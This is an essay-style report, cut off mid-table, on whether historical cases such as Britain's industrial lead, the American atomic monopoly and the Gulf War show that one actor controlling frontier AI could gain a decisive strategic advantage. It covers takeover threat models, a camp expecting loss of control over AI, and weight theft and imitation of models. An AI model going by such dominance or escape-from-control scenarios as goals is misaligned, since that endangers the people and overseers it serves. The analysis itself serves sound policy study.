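# Historical analogies for a single actor controlling the most advanced AI

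## What does it mean for one actor to control the most advanced AI, and why argue from history?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether their developers have released them or keep them for internal use. Many writers on AI and world politics ask what would follow if one state, one closely coordinated alliance or one company alone controlled those systems. No one has ever had such control, so they argue from earlier cases of dominance, above all Britain's industrial lead, the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, American power after 1945 and again after 1991, and the Cold War order.

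In the most familiar version, the single actor is a state. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay that sketches several ways the competition over AI could end, describes a nuclear-armed state that secretly builds superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every field of thought) and can then make arbitrary demands of other countries. The actor could also be an alliance. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written of democracies turning superiority in AI into a durable advantage, and of an "eternal 1991" in which they keep the upper hand. In a third version the actor is a company. Anthropic told investors that the firms with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes both statements.

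So far no one has pulled ahead like that. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal calls the AI world bipolar, dominated by the United States and China, and names three rival American firms as the largest sources of innovation. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) in May 2025, and China had 15 percent.

An actor's "control" of the most advanced AI can mean keeping others from having it or making it do what the actor wants. The historical cases bear almost entirely on the first meaning, because a steam engine or a bomb had no aims of its own. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that securing nuclear weapons comes down to controlling people, while AI safety also involves controlling a system that might outsmart its creators.

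### Four degrees of dominance

Writers on this subject use several terms for a leading position that differ greatly in strength. The weakest is primacy, which a state has when it is the strongest by a wide margin but does not command the others. The United States had primacy in 1950, when it had by far the largest economy in the world but could not give orders to the Soviet Union, which had tested its own atomic bomb the year before.

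Unipolarity describes an international system with a single great power that no other state can match. The usual example is the world after the Soviet collapse in 1991. Even then, the United States did not get its way everywhere. North Korea, for example, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 over American objections.

A decisive strategic advantage is far more than that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, though the holder might never use it. It is doubtful that anyone has ever had one. Readers debated this in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter. One proposed that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs and quickly building more. Another replied that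 the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that the bombers would have had to get through its air defences. No one can know how that war would have gone, but the reply seems strong enough that no one should treat a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon as a decisive advantage without further argument. The readers also disagreed about Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew empires of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, helped by epidemics and large numbers of local allies.

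The extreme case is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, as would a self-enforcing moral code that everyone followed. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He thinks it could end arms races, but he also sees a large danger. If one state among many goes bad, rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, and ideas from better-run countries may reach it, but none of these could correct a bad singleton.

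An actor could have a decisive strategic advantage, which is a capacity, without creating a singleton, which is an arrangement. In one of the stories in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a state wins the advantage and then gives it up, handing all people a roughly equal say over the future. The essay calls an outcome "unipolar" if a nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the course of the future. That is much stronger than what students of international relations mean when they call the 1990s unipolar, and an argument can shift from one sense to the other without anyone noticing.

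### Who expects dominance

Being the only actor with frontier AI is not the same as having any of these four kinds of power. Anyone who claims that one would lead to the other has to explain how, and experts disagree about whether it would. Amadori and colleagues sort the experts' views into three "doctrines".

People in the dominance camp expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In their account, AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, which speeds up progress and widens the leader's margin. The leader then turns that margin into weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, and swarms of autonomous drones. It uses these, or the threat of them, to shut down every other AI programme. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and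 the clearest member of this camp, thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive. A lead can be measured in capability or in clock time, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. If AI goes through several generations of improvement in three months, a follower three months behind may be too far behind in capability to compete.

The extinction camp, which includes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, largely accepts the forecast of rapid progress but expects people to lose control of the resulting AI, so that no state or company ends up dominant. The replacement camp, which includes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, expected slower progress and an AI that takes over many human tasks but leaves states, markets and the military balance recognisable.

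The classification is useful but rough. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts fit more than one category, and Amodei appears under all three headings: for the durable advantage, for a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong, and for an essay about a prosperous and fairly familiar world. Two of the four authors work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and the paper ends with a call for international coordination.

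Someone can also think an attempt at dominance is likely without expecting it to succeed. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries for a unipolar outcome and a one-quarter chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe, so the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 17 percent. The same method gives 25 percent for a multipolar outcome and 58 percent for existential catastrophe, which makes a unipolar outcome the least likely of the three. These figures are one writer's guesses.

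How a person can use history depends on which of these views they hold. If AI resembles electricity, earlier industrial and political leads are fairly direct precedents. Someone who expects one actor to dominate has to claim that earlier leads faded for reasons that self-improving AI would remove, and ought to say what those reasons are.

### Why argue from history at all

There is no past case of one actor controlling frontier AI, so the alternatives to analogy are theory and guesswork. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogical argument as one that starts from accepted similarities between two things and infers that they are similar in some further way. Such an argument can support its conclusion strongly or weakly, but it never proves it.

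Four comparisons do most of the work in this debate:

- Britain's industrial lead. Steam power was a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and improves, and people cite Britain to argue that a lead in such a technology brings wealth and reach but passes to imitators in time.
- The American atomic monopoly. In *Situational Awareness*' chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the atomic era to argue that those who have superintelligence will dominate those who do not. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* treats the same four years as an opportunity to create a singleton, one that Washington did not take.
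- American primacy after 1945 and after 1991. This case supports the hope that other states will live with a leader that offers them something, and will not resort to balancing, which means arming or allying to offset the strongest power. Amodei's "eternal 1991" belongs here.
- The Cold War order. Two armed rivals, neither able to defeat the other safely, settled into deterrence and some negotiated limits. People use it to argue that states could block an AI monopoly by threatening to sabotage it, and hold one another in check until they reach a treaty.

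Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, including a brain, an alien, a slave, a nuclear weapon and the new electricity. Each draws attention to different policies. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons raises concerns about proliferation and races between states, while comparing it to electricity raises questions about industrial change and who gains from it. Maas thinks analogies are unavoidable, but warns that settling on one hides the others and may attribute to AI traits that it lacks. Analogies have a limited effect on people's policy preferences. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "virus" put more weight on public-health measures than people who read about it as a "beast", but a majority still preferred law and order.

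Research on foreign policy gives more reason for worry. In *Analogies at War*, Khong used interviews with senior officials to study the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965. He concluded that leaders use analogies to think, as well as to justify what they have decided. If he is right, a bad analogy can lead to a bad decision. Leaders also often choose analogies badly. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, cites Khong's finding that they select them by superficial similarity. Critics of calls for an AI "Manhattan Project" make a similar complaint.

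Errors can also accumulate. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *History and Foreign Policy* (2016) describes how memories of the First World War influenced the American response to the Balkan wars of the 1990s, how the Balkans then influenced the response to Libya in 2011, and how Libya influenced policy on Syria. It recommends treating an analogy as the start of an inquiry and comparing several cases.

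### How to test a comparison

The best-known procedure comes from the Harvard historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May. As *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes it, decision-makers first list what they know, what is unclear and what they presume about the present situation. When someone offers an analogy, they write down the similarities and differences. May thought that fewer than three of each called for more discussion. Neustadt and May's model was how John F. Kennedy's advisers handled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The advisers took seriously the similarity between a surprise air strike on Cuba and Pearl Harbor, and dropped less instructive parallels with Suez and the Berlin blockade.

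Listing similarities and differences does not settle much, because two historical situations nearly always differ in more ways than they agree. A difference matters if it affects the cause of the historical outcome. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* is one example of work on this question in the philosophy of science. Suppose someone argues that the United States lost its atomic monopoly in four years, so an AI leader would lose its lead about as quickly. Both cases involve a technology of great military importance and a determined rival. The Modern War Institute's essay lists several differences. Aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test, but no such instrument is likely to reveal the first superintelligence. Private firms build AI, and some release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It is also unknown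 whether performance will keep rising with compute.

The American nuclear monopoly ended because the Soviet Union was able to build a bomb. The difference in detection does not affect that cause, since the Soviet bomb would have existed whether or not an American aircraft detected it. Open-weight models make copying easier, which points to a shorter lead for AI. Self-improvement points to a longer one, because AI systems may well help to design better AI, whereas atomic bombs did not help anyone design better atomic bombs. The comparison cannot date the end of an AI lead, but it does show that the two sides should be arguing about how soon a rival could build comparable AI.

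However carefully one fills in the lists, the small number of cases remains a hazard. War on the Rocks (2017) counted at most 13 emergences of a new nuclear power and warned that with so few observations, the choice of analogy drives the conclusion. This report uses only four cases, and three involve the same country in overlapping decades, so they are hardly independent evidence.

People also choose cases because of how they ended. The Belfer Center's *Applied History* summarises work by the political scientist Graham Allison, who found 16 cases of a rising power facing a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. This list leaves out leaders whom nobody rose to challenge, so it can't be used to estimate how often a lead goes unchallenged. Relying on well-known cases can create a similar bias, because leads with famous endings are easy to remember.

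Hindsight also makes past outcomes look more predictable than they were. The Soviet bomb of 1949 now looks inevitable, but some senior American officials at first refused to believe that their nuclear monopoly was over. Conversely, the Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that predictions of American decline in the 1950s, 1970s and 1980s proved badly overstated. Analogies also depend on knowing why a policy succeeded, which is much harder to see than the fact that it did.

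Three tests limit the comparisons to causes that matter in every case: diffusion, verification and enforcement. Diffusion is the spread of the advantage to others, whether by sale, copying, theft, migration or independent invention, and the test is how fast it happened. A lead that spreads quickly cannot support lasting dominance, however large it was at the start. Verification means checking whether a party is doing what it has promised. The test is whether outsiders could tell what the leader was doing, and whether the leader could tell what they were doing. Without verification, even rivals who would both prefer restraint have little reason to trust each other's word. The test of enforcement is who could make whom comply, or punish them if they did not, and it covers both the leader's hold over everyone else and anyone's hold over the leader.

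## Why did Britain's industrial lead not last?

By the 1850s British factories produced about two-thirds of the world's output in the newly mechanized industries, according to an estimate Harley cites in *British and European industrialization* (2013). Fifty years later the United States manufactured more than Britain did, and Germany was gaining. For more than a century British governments had tried and failed to stop foreigners from copying British techniques, but the copying began too long before the decline to fully explain it.

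### How large the lead was

Britain's share of world manufacturing output rose until 1880 and then fell, according to *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, a Macmillan textbook table.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
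| Europe as a whole | 23.2 | 28.1 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Estimates of the peak differ. In a series that Fordham University reproduces, Britain's share of world industrial production falls from 31.8 percent in 1870 to 14.0 percent in 1913, while the American share rises from 23.3 to 35.8 percent. The two series differ too much to combine, but in both Britain's share falls and the American share rises. Output per head changed more slowly. In 1870, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016), only Australia produced more per head than Britain. By 1913 the United States had overtaken Britain.

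Britain's industrial lead helped pay for a navy as large as the next two combined and an empire that ruled about a quarter of humankind. British companies came to own most of the world's undersea telegraph cables. The advantage could be overwhelming against countries without modern industry. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, which ended in 1842, and a review of the public accounts in The Spectator the next year listed £511,406 of "Chinese money" among the Treasury's receipts.

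The lead helped Britain much less against other great powers. Britain fought Russia in the Crimea in the 1850s with France and the Ottoman Empire as allies. In 1864 it did not intervene when Prussia and Austria took two duchies from Denmark, although British ministers had hinted that they would support the Danes. The political scientist Joseph Nye notes in *American Hegemony or American Primacy?* (Project Syndicate) that by the outbreak of the First World War Britain ranked only fourth among the great powers in military personnel and in GDP, and third in military spending. Britain had primacy in industry and at sea, but it never had unipolarity or anything close to a decisive strategic advantage.

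### The attempt to keep the technology at home

Parliament first restricted the export of textile equipment in 1695. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists the laws that followed. An act of 1718 covered skilled workers as well as equipment, and new textile laws came in 1749, 1774, 1781 and 1782, the last three as machines were taking over cotton spinning. In 1785 and 1786 Parliament added the metal trades and the equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. In 1799 it made recruiting coal miners to work abroad as serious an offence as recruiting factory workers.

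The Board of Trade, the government's department for commerce, coordinated the customs officers who had to enforce these bans at the ports. The officers often could not tell whether a passenger practised a forbidden trade or whether a crate held a forbidden machine.

Samuel Slater is the famous example. He started work in a Derbyshire cotton mill at the age of 10 and later, as an apprentice, learned to use the water frame, Richard Arkwright's machine for spinning cotton. At 21 he told the authorities that he was a farmer and sailed for New York. By 1793 he was running a mill in New England that copied British machinery and management. President Andrew Jackson later hailed him as the father of the American factory system, while people in Britain called him "Slater the traitor", as Duncan Weldon recounts in Engelsberg Ideas' *ASML and the West's technology dilemma*. Slater took mostly knowledge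 with him, which officers could not find by searching his luggage.

Some emigrants lied under oath. Jeremy found a letter that Samuel Mearbeck, who had left England with his cutlery tools, sent to his mother from Boston on New Year's Day 1817. When customs officers there asked how he had got away without swearing falsely, Mearbeck answered with a line from the poet Samuel Butler, to the effect that an oath belongs to the man who imposes it and not to the man who takes it for convenience.

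The techniques spread quickly. English mills first used the water frame in 1769. France had water frames within ten years, by 1779, and the Netherlands within sixteen, by 1785. Slater's American mill was about twenty-four years behind England.

According to Weldon, at least 1,000 British artisans went to France between 1710 and 1800. By the 1820s the number leaving seems to have been far larger. *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, from Grace's Guide, reproduces a newspaper report of evidence to a parliamentary committee that about 16,000 artisans from Britain registered in Paris in 1822 and 1823. The figure is second-hand, but even a fraction of it would mean that the ban on artisans leaving Britain had stopped working before Parliament lifted it in 1824.

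Foreign buyers wanted workers because a machine alone was often useless to them. Continental ironmasters, for example, recruited British puddlers, men skilled in working molten pig iron into wrought iron. But foreign employers did not depend on British workers for long. The same newspaper report describes an engineering works at Chaillot, in Paris, that employed only five or six Englishmen. Its owner, a Mr Edwards, no longer wanted them because "he can manage the French better". Once French workers had learned the trade, a British ban on emigration could no longer keep those skills out of France.

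Machines were hardly easier to keep in Britain. In August 1843, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a speaker in the Commons explained how smugglers got round the customs. They shipped a machine in parts, so that an officer could seize only some of them. Those parts were worthless without the rest, so hardly anyone else would buy them, and the owners could get them back for a nominal sum and then export them. The speaker added that the ban covered old and clumsy machines but left out new and valuable ones. Engineers had developed new machines since Parliament drew up its list.

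Parliament repealed the bans in stages, starting with the ban on emigration in 1824. In 1825 a committee recommended ending the ban on exporting machinery too, but Parliament kept it and the government allowed exceptions. By 1843 Treasury orders permitted the export of most machines on the prohibited list, according to a speaker in the Lords quoted in Hansard. Britain was also moving towards free trade, and one member of Parliament observed, in Hansard's *Exportation of machinery*, that machinery was the only article whose export Britain still prohibited. The ban ended in August 1843.

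### Did the bans achieve anything?

Jeremy, who worked through the Board of Trade's records, concluded that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' great ingenuity. One contradiction came from the order of repeal. Between 1824 and 1843, an engineer could legally move to France with everything he knew about a spinning machine, but he might need permission to send the machine.

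Weldon reports a more positive view of the bans, which he describes as the consensus of economic historians. Skilled workers and machines regularly got out despite the bans, but the bans made Britain's methods more expensive to copy and significantly delayed their use abroad.

Both can be right, because a law that fails to stop smuggling may still make it costly. It is hard to say how long a delay the bans caused. The water frame reached France within ten years, so the bans cannot have delayed its arrival there by more than that, and some of those years would have passed anyway while French manufacturers heard of the machine, found the money and learned to run it. The bans may have slowed its wider use for longer.

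Differences in wages and coal prices are a rival explanation for slow copying. Harley points out that wages were higher in Britain than almost anywhere else and that coal was cheap. British inventors therefore looked for machines that saved labour and burned fuel. Where wages were low and coal was expensive, small improvements of that kind did not lower costs, so a manufacturer might not adopt them even if they were freely available. Weldon's verdict would be stronger with a way to separate this effect from the effect of the law.

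The machine makers thought the export bans did harm. The mathematician Charles Babbage put their case in 1832, arguing that the law sacrificed the interests of people who built machines to those of people who used them, though the builders were more skilled and better paid. He thought free exports would enlarge this valuable class of workers. British manufacturers would still get new machines first, he argued, because a maker offers an invention to his nearest and best customers. London machine makers already charged foreigners between 5 and 25 percent more.

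Babbage also explained step by step why a follower stays behind. A manufacturer in a poorer country first notices that a rival's price has fallen. He works harder and economises, but the price keeps falling. He examines the rival's cloth for clues to how it was made, usually without success. He travels to see the factories, has trouble getting in, and falls back on questioning workmen, some of whom mislead him. Even with perfect drawings, he cannot build the machine as cheaply or as well as its inventor. Even if all this takes only two or three years, the inventor has by then recovered much of the outlay and can cut the price again. A witness Babbage quotes thought that a cotton manufacturer who had left Manchester seven years earlier would be driven out of business by those who had stayed, unless he had kept up with the improvements since.

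The machine makers had the stronger argument about the bans, but they were too confident that Britain would keep its lead. The parliamentary committee that Babbage quotes reported the opinion that British manufacturers would keep their superiority "for ages", even if Europe had every British tool and any number of British artisans. But the United States passed Britain in total manufacturing within about 75 years.

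### What ended the lead

Other countries had to copy British technology to catch up, but copying did not determine when they did. The French had the water frame by 1779, when Britain's share of world manufacturing was still tiny. That share then grew roughly fivefold between 1800 and 1880, even as the leaks continued through the years of Slater, the 16,000 artisans and the repeal of the bans.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains the loss of Britain's lead by looking at which country put a general-purpose technology to use across its economy fastest. Other writers on the rise and fall of great powers tend to focus on which country led in inventing the key technologies of the age. The gains from a general-purpose technology come slowly, because so much else has to change around it. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives the example of the electric motor. A factory that only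 swapped its steam engine for a motor saved little energy. The large gains came after factories rebuilt their whole power system so that each machine had its own motor. Such changes depend more on large numbers of competent engineers with a common training than on a few brilliant ones.

In Ding's account, Britain benefited from the first Industrial Revolution because it had many people who could build, fit and repair iron machinery. European scientists led in much of the research in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another, helped by a wide supply of trained mechanical engineers. Britain needed to adopt the newer methods faster at home, because a ban on exports could not stop the United States from doing so.

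Size mattered as well as adoption. Macmillan also prints the economic historian Paul Bairoch's index of manufacturing per head, which sets Britain in 1900 at 100. The United States stood at 69 that year and Germany at 52. The United States was still well behind Britain per head when it passed Britain in total output, but it had about 76 million people to Britain's 41 million. By 1913 it was ahead per head as well, by 126 to 115. A small country can keep a lead over large ones only while they make poor use of the technology.

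Harley raises a more basic doubt about how much of Britain's wealth came from the new machines. He argues that the famous industries were too small a part of the economy to account for British prosperity, which began well before them. By an estimate he cites, German manufacturing workers in 1871 produced 93 percent as much per head as British ones, but output per worker across the whole German economy was only 60 percent of the British level. Much of the difference lay in farming, where German productivity was 56 percent of Britain's. Ding's claim is compatible with this, but it is narrower than people sometimes make it. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said that his book tries to explain how technology produced Britain's rise, if technology was what drove it, and not the rise as a whole.

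Ding's theory sometimes favors the leader. Ding and Dafoe argue that an army needs a strong civilian industry behind it to make full use of a general-purpose technology. They therefore disagree with scholars who have expected such technologies to spread quickly from leaders to laggards and even out military strength. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in battle in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak, and it fell behind Britain in electrifying its forces. It took Russia until 1930 to generate as much electricity per head as Britain had in 1910. By this reasoning, a country with a large AI industry and many trained engineers could stay ahead for decades even if all the important methods were public.

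How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of advantage. Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that his analysis concerned economic growth and had less bearing on other ways in which AI might affect national security, so it is weak evidence against views like Aschenbrenner's, that a few months' lead will yield decisive weapons. AI may also be adopted faster than earlier technologies were. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity because people had to redesign them, but capable AI systems could do much of that work themselves. For this reason, some forecasters expect an AI leader to repeat or exceed Britain's rise.

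### A second Great Divergence?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI would bring a second "Great Divergence" if it proved as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Historians use the term for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, after centuries in which most economies had grown at similarly slow rates. The paper compares countries on investment, performance and adoption but does not make a forecast. It mostly leaves aside AI that could do everything people can, which is the kind the dominance camp has in mind.

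Some figures suggest that the United States is pulling ahead in AI. American companies received $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion for Chinese companies, although the Chinese state was expected to add about $56 billion in 2025. Developers trained almost all Chinese models on American hardware. The large American share of the world's compute also suggests a growing lead, but the Council's figure for that share is a rough guide because its dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the total.

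Other figures suggest the opposite. Citing a Microsoft report from November 2025, the Council notes that seven countries had models among the top 200, and that the last of these, Israel, was only 11 months behind the American frontier. Use is even more widespread: Americans accounted for 19 percent of ChatGPT traffic, and middle-income countries for about half of all generative AI use in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent, partly because they lack electricity.

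The historical divergence is a poor precedent for one country's dominance because it separated a group of countries from the rest of the world. Between 1750 and 1900, Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from 23 to 62 percent, while China's fell from 33 to 6 percent and South Asia's from about 25 to 2 percent. Britain lost first place within the leading group, but the group stayed ahead. This is a reason to expect a lasting gap between countries that use AI widely and countries that cannot. It doesn't suggest that the United States would stay far ahead of China, which builds and uses AI on a large scale.

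The Council describes the Trump administration's aim as American dominance in AI, partly through exports of American technology. That resembles British policy after 1843 more than the earlier export bans. British machine makers profited from selling abroad, but some of their customers became competitors.

### People, machines and files

Textile knowledge was held by people and built into machines, and part of AI knowledge is too. A researcher who changes employers brings methods along, much as Slater did. Chips correspond to the textile machines, and export controls on chips are the closest modern equivalent of the British bans. But the cotton industry had nothing like a trained model, which is a file of numbers.

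The French mill owner who smuggled in a spinning machine still had to hire someone who knew how to run it. An AI model's skills are in its file, so someone who steals the file needs enough chips to run the model but doesn't need the people who made it. A stolen model would go out of date, as the Manchester manufacturer's knowledge did, but in months instead of seven years. The exception would be a model good enough to do AI research, which could help the thief keep up.

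A company can also guard the file far more securely than Britain could guard a spinning frame. Frames earned money only in mills, where thousands of workers saw them, and any of those workers might emigrate. A company can serve millions of customers from a few guarded data centres while giving hardly anyone access to the file. It sells the model's answers, as Britain sold yarn abroad while forbidding the export of the machines that spun it. Rivals could learn little about the machines from the yarn, but they can learn more from a model's answers by collecting large numbers of them and training another model to imitate them. The company can prevent this by keeping its best model for internal use, but then it gives up the sales and the rest of the economy can't use the model. On Ding's theory, most of the national gain would come from that wider use.

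An AI lead might end more suddenly than Britain's did. Britain lost its secrets gradually, as artisans emigrated and machines were shipped abroad, and no single loss mattered much. A well-guarded AI model might not leak for years, but a single theft of its weights could then give a rival the whole model. A developer can also choose to release the weights publicly. Even if the leader keeps its weights secret, rivals can train comparable models, as developers in several countries had done by late 2025.

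## Could an AI lead grow into dominance when Britain's did not?

Britain led the world in industry for most of a century but never came close to ruling it, because its rivals were too close behind. Two writers have asked whether a lead in AI could go further. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that when technology moves fast enough, a lead of a year or two might give as much advantage as a lead of a generation did in the nineteenth century. Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that a country whose growth keeps accelerating might leave every other economy behind without fighting anyone. Kokotajlo has since withdrawn his argument, and the flaw he found in it is also the main difficulty for Davidson's.

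### A 30-year lead in three years

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) put the chance that one AI project would be able to take over the world, if it chose to, at 30 percent or more. He accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. But he disagreed with the many people who concluded from it that no single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. They expected that progress would be gradual, that trade and theft would spread it, and that coalitions would offset whoever was in front.

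He starts by imagining wars between different periods. Several times in the past 300 years, he claims, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years before. He measures the gap in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead gives the stronger side about a 90 percent chance of winning. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. A state that had got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries could therefore have beaten them all. None did, because several states were always near the front and kept each other in check.

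He then considers faster technological progress. If technology moves 10 times as fast, three years bring as much change as 30 used to. At 100 times the pace, the same change takes a little under four months. A lead of between four months and three years should then be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo argued that one project could get this far ahead without producing more innovations than everyone else combined, by hoarding its discoveries. If each project can either publish a discovery or keep it secret, everyone can use what is published, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, even if the others together discover far more. Leaks and the need for income would shrink the lead, but he doubted that either would speed up along with the technology. Spies and disloyal employees would still work at human speed, and investors already supported AI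 companies for years without a profit. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and still took four more years to build its own.

Kokotajlo knew about Britain's failed export bans but did not think they undermined his argument, because an AI project would have to keep secrets inside one organisation for a few years, whereas Britain had to keep them across a whole economy for decades.

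In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early on and rely on money from investors or governments. The front-runner begins a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and the low end of that range is well short of the 30 years his argument requires.

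### Why Kokotajlo withdrew the argument

In January 2021 Kokotajlo published *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), in which he said his original argument was wrong. He had confused a lead measured by the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks with a lead measured in clock time.

Suppose a field produces 10 new ideas a year and the leading project holds 30 that nobody else has. The others need three years to find that many, so the leader is three years ahead. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give a lead of only about four months. The leader would need 300 unshared ideas to stay three years ahead.

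Kokotajlo's premise is that conquest took a 30-year lead at the old pace, and 30 years at 10 ideas a year is also 300 ideas. The speed-up cuts the lead a conqueror needs from 30 years to three, but it cuts this project's actual lead from three years to four months. The project therefore has a tenth of the lead it needs both before and after the speed-up. The original argument included the first effect but not the second.

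The lead survives in one situation, when every project keeps all of its ideas secret. Each project then speeds up only because of its own earlier discoveries. Kokotajlo compares this with two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, a three-year lead would stay at three years, but the leader would be ahead by more and more ideas as the pace of discovery rose.

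Real AI projects share much of their knowledge. Suppose the leader makes 10 percent of its new discoveries in-house and takes the other 90 percent from public sources. Most of its acceleration then comes from discoveries that speed up its rival equally. Its lead measured in progress still grows slightly, but its lead measured in time shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a speed-up would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

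He still argues that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for dominance if a project still had it once progress was that fast, and that leads of that length are fairly common in technology today. He no longer claims that a project would have a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead. He makes an exception for a company that did 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, which he thinks would probably have enough.

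Christiano had conceded more than Kokotajlo expected. He agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubted it only for smaller actors such as companies. The retraction also seems to leave the case for a state stronger than the case for smaller actors, since a government can classify research across a whole country and so keep more of the country's progress to itself.

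### Would 30 years have been enough?

The part about conquest depends on the quality of its historical evidence. Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, relies mainly on navies. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, newer ships replaced those within about a decade, and the pattern continued through the British battleship *Dreadnought* and beyond. By "obsolete" he means roughly that one new ship could sink all the old ones together. He thinks much the same is true of fighter aircraft built 30 years apart.

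These examples show how fast ships improved and how short the leads were. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad in 1859, and Britain launched a better one in 1860. Britain launched *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had launched a battleship of the same type by 1908. All the great powers' old fleets went out of date together. No great power ever had a 30-year lead over another, so the claim about what such a lead would have done is untested between great powers, though not refuted. A navy also cannot occupy a continent, and the Germany of 1939 would have had trouble fuelling its tanks from the oil industry of 1910.

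Colonial conquest is better evidence. A handful of industrial powers divided up most of the world, and Kokotajlo argues that any one of them could have taken Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not stood in the way. But winning battles does not guarantee control of a country. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the 1980s war against the Soviet Union. American forces and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power within weeks, but the Taliban retook the country 20 years later. Bostrom's definition requires complete world domination, which is much more than an initial military victory.

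Aschenbrenner prefers the analogy of the 1991 Gulf War. According to *Situational Awareness*, Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, at least as many troops, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he infers that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

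The comparison assumes that technology produced the result. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) found that technology alone could not explain why the Gulf War coalition lost so few soldiers. The US Marines fought in 1960s tanks, without the thermal sights or armour of the Army's newest model, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At a training centre in the Mojave Desert, an expert opposing force with simulated Soviet T-72s, the tank that Iraq's best units used, almost always beat US Army units with the newest tanks.

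Biddle concludes that the new weapons were so deadly because the Iraqis made mistakes that the weapons could exploit. Even the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles stopped no shells, and in the flat desert they made each tank's position visible from thousands of metres away. The Guard's forward posts also failed to warn the main force of the attack.

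Researchers had made a vehicle-by-vehicle reconstruction of one battle, fought at a map line called 73 Easting, and could rerun it on a computer under different conditions.

| Simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 2 |
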